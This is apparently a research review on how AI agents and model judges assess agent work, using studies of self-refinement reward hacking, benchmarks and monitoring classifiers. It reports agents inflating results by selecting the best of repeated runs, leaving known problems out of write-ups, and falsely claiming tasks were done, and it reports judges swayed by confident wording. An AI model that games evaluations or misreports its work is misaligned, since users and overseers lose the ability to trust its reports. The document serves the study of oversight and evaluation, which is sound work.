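If quality and the judge's errors vary equally, half of the lead reflects better quality. If the drafts are so similar that the standard deviation of their quality is a third of that of the judge's errors, only a tenth does. A written critique can speed up the process because it shows the agent which changes the judge will reward.

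In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for this drift in repeated revisions of 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model scored each essay against a list of criteria and gave advice, a second copy revised it, and the two repeated this for five rounds. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is mainly of historical interest.

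The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same criteria. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so they couldn't reward an essay merely for having changed.

With GPT-3.5, the model and human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the model's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or declined in later rounds. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human ratings of its later essays were rising, so the two sets of scores didn't move in opposite directions.

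Pan, He and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, overrate the same qualities in writing, and that revision pushes the essay towards those qualities. One of their controls makes this less convincing. When another copy of the model scored each essay without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If shared bias were the cause, this copy should have overrated the essays too. It seems more likely that the judge's standards shifted during the conversation, perhaps because the conversation showed that the author had followed its advice.

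That explanation doesn't fit all the results either. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap between model and human scores was clear when both saw one round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. If the judge drifts because it can see its own earlier advice, it should also drift when only it has the longer history. Each condition had 23 essays, so some of this pattern may be due to chance.

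The remedy depends on the cause. If the judge's standards drift, a fresh copy of the model that sees only the latest version will detect that the work has stopped improving. If the essay has instead come to suit the model's preferences, a fresh copy will overrate it too, and only a different kind of judge, such as a person or a test, will help.

Rajasekaran saw milder signs of the same problem in an earlier experiment on web-page design, where a generator revised its pages over 5 to 15 rounds of criticism. The evaluator's scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also tended to grow more complicated. A phrase in the criteria about museum-quality designs pushed the pages towards one look. Even the first drafts, made before any criticism, were better than pages made without the criteria, so the generator could adapt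 to the evaluator's standards just by reading them.

Rajasekaran gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores that matched the engineer's preferences, to keep its scores steady. Keeping every version would be another easy safeguard, since a person could go back to the one from the middle of the run.

### Write-ups that leave out what the agent knew

Sometimes an agent judges its work accurately but still presents it as better than it is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this in two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The research group Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and asked it for a new method of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

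Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous assessment that ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both write-ups implied that the methods had worked.

The models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Such runs differ by chance, so the best one makes the method look better than it is. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing. As with the flattering judge, the agent benefits from errors in how its work is evaluated, but here the errors are random measurement noise, which the agent exploits by selecting the best run.

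The transcripts show that both models recognised what the reruns would do. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's write-up didn't mention them. A more perceptive self-review would not have helped, because the models' reasoning already contained the objection.

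The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that none of this was directly untrue. The write-ups were misleading because of what the models left out, so checking each sentence would have revealed little, and the researchers had to examine the underlying work.

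Two newer models had probably been trained on the human-written paper, and their reports had similar gaps. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the published one. It had searched the code it was given for the published method's abbreviation, but its report never mentioned that method. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

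Owen and Bye leave open whether the inflated results reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, though in each case the user gets a report that claims too much. Fable 5's remark about fishing makes it hard to believe that the model was simply unaware of the problem, at least in those reruns. But a model can notice a problem during a long project and then fail to mention it in the report, and one research task is not enough to tell whether the omission was intentional.

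In another experiment, agents acknowledged the faults in their work but did little to fix them. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a study in which researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to investigate questions from unpublished research papers. The agents reviewed their drafts with a second agent and outside reviewing tools.

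These reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made. Over ten rounds on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance, but it was still too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. The agents' larger failure was that they largely didn't fix the problems and kept pursuing unpromising lines of research. When the outside tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

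## Judges that read only the agent's transcript

If an agent judges its own work badly, a second model could read the record of the trial and decide whether the task is done. This takes little compute and requires no access to the systems the agent worked on. But nearly all of the judge's information about the outcome comes through the agent, including any false claims the agent makes about it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested judges on false success, in which an agent reports that a task is done although the environment's records show that it isn't. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database contains no refund. A crash or an apology would have alerted the customer, who instead leaves believing the agent's confident report that the problem is solved.

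### How often failed work ends in a claim of success

Advani's main source was tau2-bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent to change a flight, return goods or fix a phone. A program compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. Advani collected 9,876 published trials by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 of these trials, and in 616 of the failures (36%) the agent's last message claimed success. In another 44%, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, asked whether to go ahead, or passed the customer to a person. The remaining 20% were unclear.

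The 36% is a share of failures, not of claims of success, so it works like a miss rate with the agent as its own evaluator. If all 8,146 successful trials ended in a claim of success, about 7% of the agents' success claims were false. That percentage would be somewhat higher if some did not.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasoned at length before these claims, but mostly about why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

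Advani labeled the trials by searching each last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been", and for admissions such as "I cannot". A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 183. This method can still count a trial as a false success when the last message is true, because a trial fails if any part of the final state is wrong. For example, an agent might cancel an order, refund the wrong card, and mention only the cancellation in its last message.

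The other benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this wording problem. Its agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and music, and can record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents whose design includes reflection recorded "success" on 874 (75%) of the 1,169 failed trials that had a status. The rate was about the same for the only other design Advani analysed.

That 75% depends heavily on which trials Advani left out. Advani excluded two further designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, so their status carried no information. Advani also excluded trials that ended without any status, and the reflection design had 823 of those. If they all failed, the share of failures with a false claim falls from 75% to 44%. Reported successes were still unreliable, since 874 of the 1,224 trials that the reflection agents marked as successes (71%) had failed. The models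 were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder, all far behind current ones.

False claims are still common with newer models. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran the official graders on saved work from a benchmark of professional tasks to check that each supposed failure was real. Across 97 tasks, they confirmed 17 false claims by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three other models fell in between. Under their strict standard, partly correct work counted as failed. About half of Sonnet's false claims were milder, such as saying that every check had passed when its own figures fell short.

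In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review every file in a collection. The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 reviews, and in 409 of those they claimed to have read everything. The researchers counted a file as read even if the agent had seen only one line of it.

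These rates have different denominators, so they don't rank the models or the tasks:

| Setting | Counted among | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, all three domains | 1,730 failed trials | 616 (36%) |
| AppWorld, design with reflection | 1,169 failed trials with a status | 874 (75%) |
| Professional tasks, Claude Opus 5 | 97 tasks, failed or not | 17 (18%) |
| Professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 tasks, failed or not | 55 (57%) |
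| File reviews, 12 models | 774 incomplete reviews | 409 (53%) |

In the file reviews, a short program can detect the false claim by comparing it with the record, which lists every file the agent opened. Customer-service failures are harder to spot, since the agent may have called all the expected tools but passed a wrong value to one.

### How confident language misled the judges

Advani gave customer-service trials to five judge models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge worked under five prompts. The first asked only whether the agent had completed the task. The second asked the same question but left out the agent's last message. The third gave the judge a checklist. The fourth left out all the agent's own words, so the judge saw only the customer's requests and the tool calls with their results. The fifth instructed the judge to go through the trial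 turn by turn.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here measures how well their ratings separated false successes from real ones, with 0.5 meaning chance. The best of the 25 combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the last message, scored 0.640. GPT-4o with the plain question scored 0.488.

Confident closing language contributed to the judges' errors. Advani compared failed trials in which the agent claimed success with failed trials in which it admitted failure. A good judge would have rated the two about equally, but these judges rated the admitted failure as worse in 70% to 82% of pairs.

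That comparison can't fully separate the effect of the wording from other differences between the trials, but a smaller experiment isolates it. Advani took trials in which the agent had admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite only the last message, so that it confidently announced success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each switched their verdict on 11 of 45 trials.

Still, the agent's wording can't be the whole explanation. Removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without it. With all of the agent's words removed, the best score was 0.605. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken. A judge could in principle have checked these against the tool calls, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632.

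So these judges seem to have had much of the evidence and failed to use it, though they may have read shortened records. Advani's trained classifiers, described below, used records with every tool result cut to 300 characters. If the judges got the same records, some of the evidence was missing.

Shortening a transcript can stop judges from reaching the correct verdict. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took records that judges had assessed correctly and hid some of the detail. The judges lost 31% of their correct verdicts when one summary step replaced several steps, 31% of another set when a helper agent's work was hidden, and 20% when the earlier history was condensed. Some judges switched to a wrong verdict and others stopped giving one. Restoring the detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

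### When a judge can find the fault in the record

A judge can do well from the transcript alone if the fault visibly departs from a known procedure. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with written rules and planted one fault at a time in otherwise correct trials. In some, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. Its final reply was the same as in the correct trial, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply could not detect the fault.

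The judge was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, a small and fairly old model. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 33% of the correct trials as faulty. When it saw the steps and had to check each one, it detected all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms in 100 correct trials. But it detected only 9 of 50 invented promises in the reply itself. The instruction to check steps apparently led it to overlook what the agent told the customer.

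Advani's turn-by-turn prompt asked for something similar and didn't help. The most likely reason for the difference is that Mohammadi's correct trials all follow one short script, so a missing step stands out. Real failures are harder to spot because the agent may take every necessary step and still change the wrong booking.

Evidence missing from a transcript can also help a judge. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a flight booking, skipped the page snapshot it needed to see the result, and wrote "Perfect!" It then put both flights in the user's calendar as confirmed. The transcript shows that the agent never checked whether the booking went through, though not whether it did. In that study, a model judge could generally spot false claims by checking them against the tool calls. A judge that fails every trial without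 evidence of success would have rejected the booking, but it would also reject trials that succeeded without a final check.

### Why simple classifiers did better

Advani also trained much simpler programs to recognise false success from the words and pairs of words in a trial. One scored an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. It took about a thousandth of a second per trial, compared with four seconds for a model judge.

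The classifiers had the advantage of training on thousands of trials with known outcomes. Confident wording is common in both real and false successes, so a classifier trained on both learns to give it little weight and rely on subtler differences. The judges relied on general expectations about what finished work looks like.

Some of the classifier's score may come from a shortcut. Telecom trials make up 44% of the real successes but only 2% of the false ones. A program that could do nothing except recognise telecom trials, and rated all of them as safe, would already score

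$$0.5 + \frac{0.976 - 0.557}{2} \approx 0.71$$

where 0.976 and 0.557 are the shares of false and real successes that come from the other two domains. The classifier also scored 0.83 on the smaller set of trials that Advani used for the judges, which was more evenly balanced between domains. If those trials weren't in its training data, it had learned a good deal more than the shortcut.

Little of what the classifier learned carried over to a new kind of work. Classifiers trained on airline trials and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, averaged 0.66 to 0.69, close to the best judge's score. With 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, the simplest classifier got back to 0.83. Someone still has to check a few hundred real outcomes before the classifier is useful.

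One of Advani's comparisons makes the judges look worse than they were. If a person reviews the 10% of trials that look most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%, but these figures come from different mixes of trials. The share of false successes in a test set equals the share of trials flagged, times the share of flags that are right, divided by the share of false successes found. This gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 7%, for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or 45%, for the judge. When 45% of trials are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of trials can find at most 22% of the false successes. The judge's 13% is still poor, but the AUROC figures are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the mix.

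The AppWorld results need even more caution. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but every trial in the test had failed. The task was to separate failures that the agent recorded as "success" from those it recorded as "fail", which can be read directly from the status field. A perfect judge would have called them all failures and scored 0.5. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a judge or a classifier can tell real success from false success.

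Advani recommends the classifiers only for choosing which trials a person should look at. Half the trials that the classifier flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms, so it couldn't replace checking the database.

### When the customer can check the result

In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, the agent claimed success in 15 of 442 failures, or 3%, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in retail. The telecom customer is also simulated but has its own tools. If the agent says the phone is working again, the customer can try it and report that it isn't.

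Advani treats the idea that an independent check prevents false success as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain where the customer can check, and it differs from the others in more than the customer's tools. In 79% of telecom failures, the agent's last message matched the phrases for giving up or handing over, but that may be normal in technical support whether or not the customer can check.

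The phrase search may also fit telecom less well, because it looks for words such as "refunded" and "booked" and would miss "your data is working again". But this can't account for the whole gap, because even if every unclear telecom message were a false claim, the share would rise only to 21%.

In a controlled test reported in *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), four models wrote code for mechanical parts such as flanges and brackets, and geometry software measured the results exactly. When the models wrote a part in one go, 22 of 156 attempts produced a valid-looking part that the model called finished but that failed a requirement. That number fell to 5 when the harness blocked any claim that a part was finished until the model had seen measurements of its final version.

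In a third version, the models got the same measurements but could change the code and claim completion in the same reply, without measuring the new part. The measurements alone cut false claims from 22 to 14, and adding the rule about claims cut them to 5. Rodrigues and colleagues credit the rule for the improvement, but by these counts the measurements contributed about as much. The models still did best when they had to use the check. The telecom agents were under no such rule, which is another reason to be careful about crediting the customer's tools for the 3%.

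### An agent that kept improving a sign-up page

Customer-service records contain most of what a judge needs, even if the judges used it badly. For other goals, the record lacks the deciding evidence. For example, a website's owner may want more people to sign up, but nobody can tell from the text of a new page whether they will.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied an agent that repeatedly edited a sign-up page. A program simulated how many visitors from a fixed group would sign up, based on four features: whether the page had a clear button or link to start, how large the page was, how many steps the process had, and how long the text was. The agent couldn't see the program or its results, and the researchers tested before each run that it had no way to reach them.

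Each edit went to an evaluator, which either kept it or restored the previous page. The researchers compared three evaluators, with three runs of six edits for each, or 54 edits in total. The agent claimed that all 54 were improvements, but 56% of them brought no extra sign-ups.

One evaluator accepted an edit if the agent had changed the files and said why. The agent always did both, so this evaluator accepted every edit. Another was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete page, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt included instructions to demand evidence, reject by default, and beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier. The last evaluator accepted an edit only if the simulated sign-ups rose. The page started with about 33 sign-ups, and the counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

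| Evaluator | Edits accepted, of 18 | Accepted edits that made things worse | Improvements rejected | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge reading the record | 9 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The 44% that Park and Choi report for the judge is the share of its accepted edits that didn't help (4 of 9). The judge accepted 4 of the 10 edits that didn't help, a miss rate of 40%, and 5 of the 8 that did. This is a little better than accepting edits at random, but with 18 decisions the difference could easily be chance.

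In one run, relying on the agent's own verdict let the page get worse. The agent described all six of its edits as improvements. The first three removed needless steps and added a clear heading and button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added a line about other customers, an email box and a testimonial. Each sounds like standard marketing advice, but each lost a few sign-ups, bringing the total down to 91.

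Similar edits misled the judge. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23, and wrote that the banner made the page easier to use. It also rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups, on the grounds that links might be broken. Its third mistaken rejection is more debatable. The agent had removed the step in which users confirm their email address, and the judge objected that this would only bring in unverified accounts. The change gained seven sign-ups in the simulator, but a real business might well agree with the judge.

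The judge of the sign-up page failed because it lacked information about how the simulated visitors would react. It was skeptical enough, unlike the tester that found real bugs and approved the work anyway.

### When the page shows whether it succeeded

Park and Choi then gave the same agent and evaluators a task with explicit requirements. The page had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, the process had to have exactly three steps, and the text had to be 40 to 80 words long. The judge could check the page against this list.

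In an earlier version of the experiment, the judge saw only part of long files, and 17% of the edits it accepted had made no progress. After the researchers showed it whole files, the exact changes and its past verdicts, it accepted every edit that met a further requirement and rejected every one that didn't. Half of the edits that the agent itself accepted still made no progress, because nothing checked its claims against the list of requirements.

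In the first task, the judge also had the complete page, and the simulator calculated the sign-ups from the page alone. The judge lacked the formula for that calculation. Park and Choi's description of the difference, roughly as one between seeing the record and seeing the world, therefore doesn't fit this task. Nobody has such a formula for real visitors, so the only way to learn how many sign up is to count them. A judge can work from the page if the goal is a property of the page, but needs outside measurements if the goal depends on how people respond to it.

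### A bare verdict from outside

The evaluator that used simulated sign-ups also gave the agent the number of sign-ups and the change in that number. To find out whether these figures helped, Park and Choi ran a version in which the agent learned only whether its edit had been accepted. The page ended with 110 sign-ups on average, compared with 113 when the agent saw the figures.

The benefit seems to have come mainly from undoing bad edits. The agent proposed about as many bad edits in both versions, so the figures didn't noticeably improve its ideas. However, the runs ended anywhere from 92 to 130, and with only three runs of each version, a moderate benefit from the figures could have gone unnoticed. An explanation might also be more useful in larger or more complicated projects than on a page with four features that matter.

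Park and Choi call the experiment a pilot, and several of its results follow from the design. The sign-up evaluator made no errors because the researchers defined an error by the same sign-ups it used. The evaluator based on the agent's own verdict accepted every edit because the researchers built it to accept every claimed improvement, so it isn't a fair test of an agent that reviews its work critically. They also widened their definition of an error after drafting their plan. The draft counted only edits with exactly no effect. By that definition, no evaluator made errors on the sign-up task, since all the bad edits they accepted did harm. The new definition is more sensible, and Park and Choi report both results.

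The study's biggest limit is that its visitors were simulated. The researchers chose how much each feature mattered, and the judge would have looked better if the simulator had rewarded testimonials. They defend the simulator by citing large experiments on real websites, where most of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help. They also report the same pattern in a single anonymous case from a real web service. Its agent approved all 57 work cycles it assessed over about six weeks, while sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat.

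Real sign-ups are also much noisier than simulated ones. Suppose 1,000 people see each version of a page and about 10% sign up. Chance alone will typically make two equally good versions differ by about 13 sign-ups. An edit that lowers the expected count by 6 will look like an improvement about a third of the time. An evaluator that keeps every edit with a higher count would keep many of these harmful edits, so it would need more visitors or a stricter threshold.

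### Letting the judge inspect the result

Many agent tasks leave behind something a judge can examine directly, such as a database or a spreadsheet. In earlier experiments, evaluators that could see the final web page helped an agent retry, but those experiments did not test a judge without the page. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the same model judge 516 trials twice, once from the transcript alone and once with tools to search the web or open the finished work. The trials involved web research, files, databases and office software.

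The judges' F1 scores combine the share of accepted trials that are correct with the share of correct trials that the judge accepts. With the tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The gains were largest for PowerPoint files, where a list of mouse clicks reveals little about how a slide looks. GPT-5 mini's score on those files rose from 45 to 76.

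Access to tools doesn't make up for every weakness in a judge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 from the record alone, higher than GPT-5 mini scored with the tools. Shi and colleagues didn't test the strongest models with tools, so the best combination may score well above 77.

A program that reads the application's data can be even more reliable. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 finished tasks in desktop software. A checking program agreed with them on 113 and a model judge on 95. Some mistakes that make a task fail are barely visible on the screen, such as when an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. A program that reads the cells will detect this if its author knew which cells to check.
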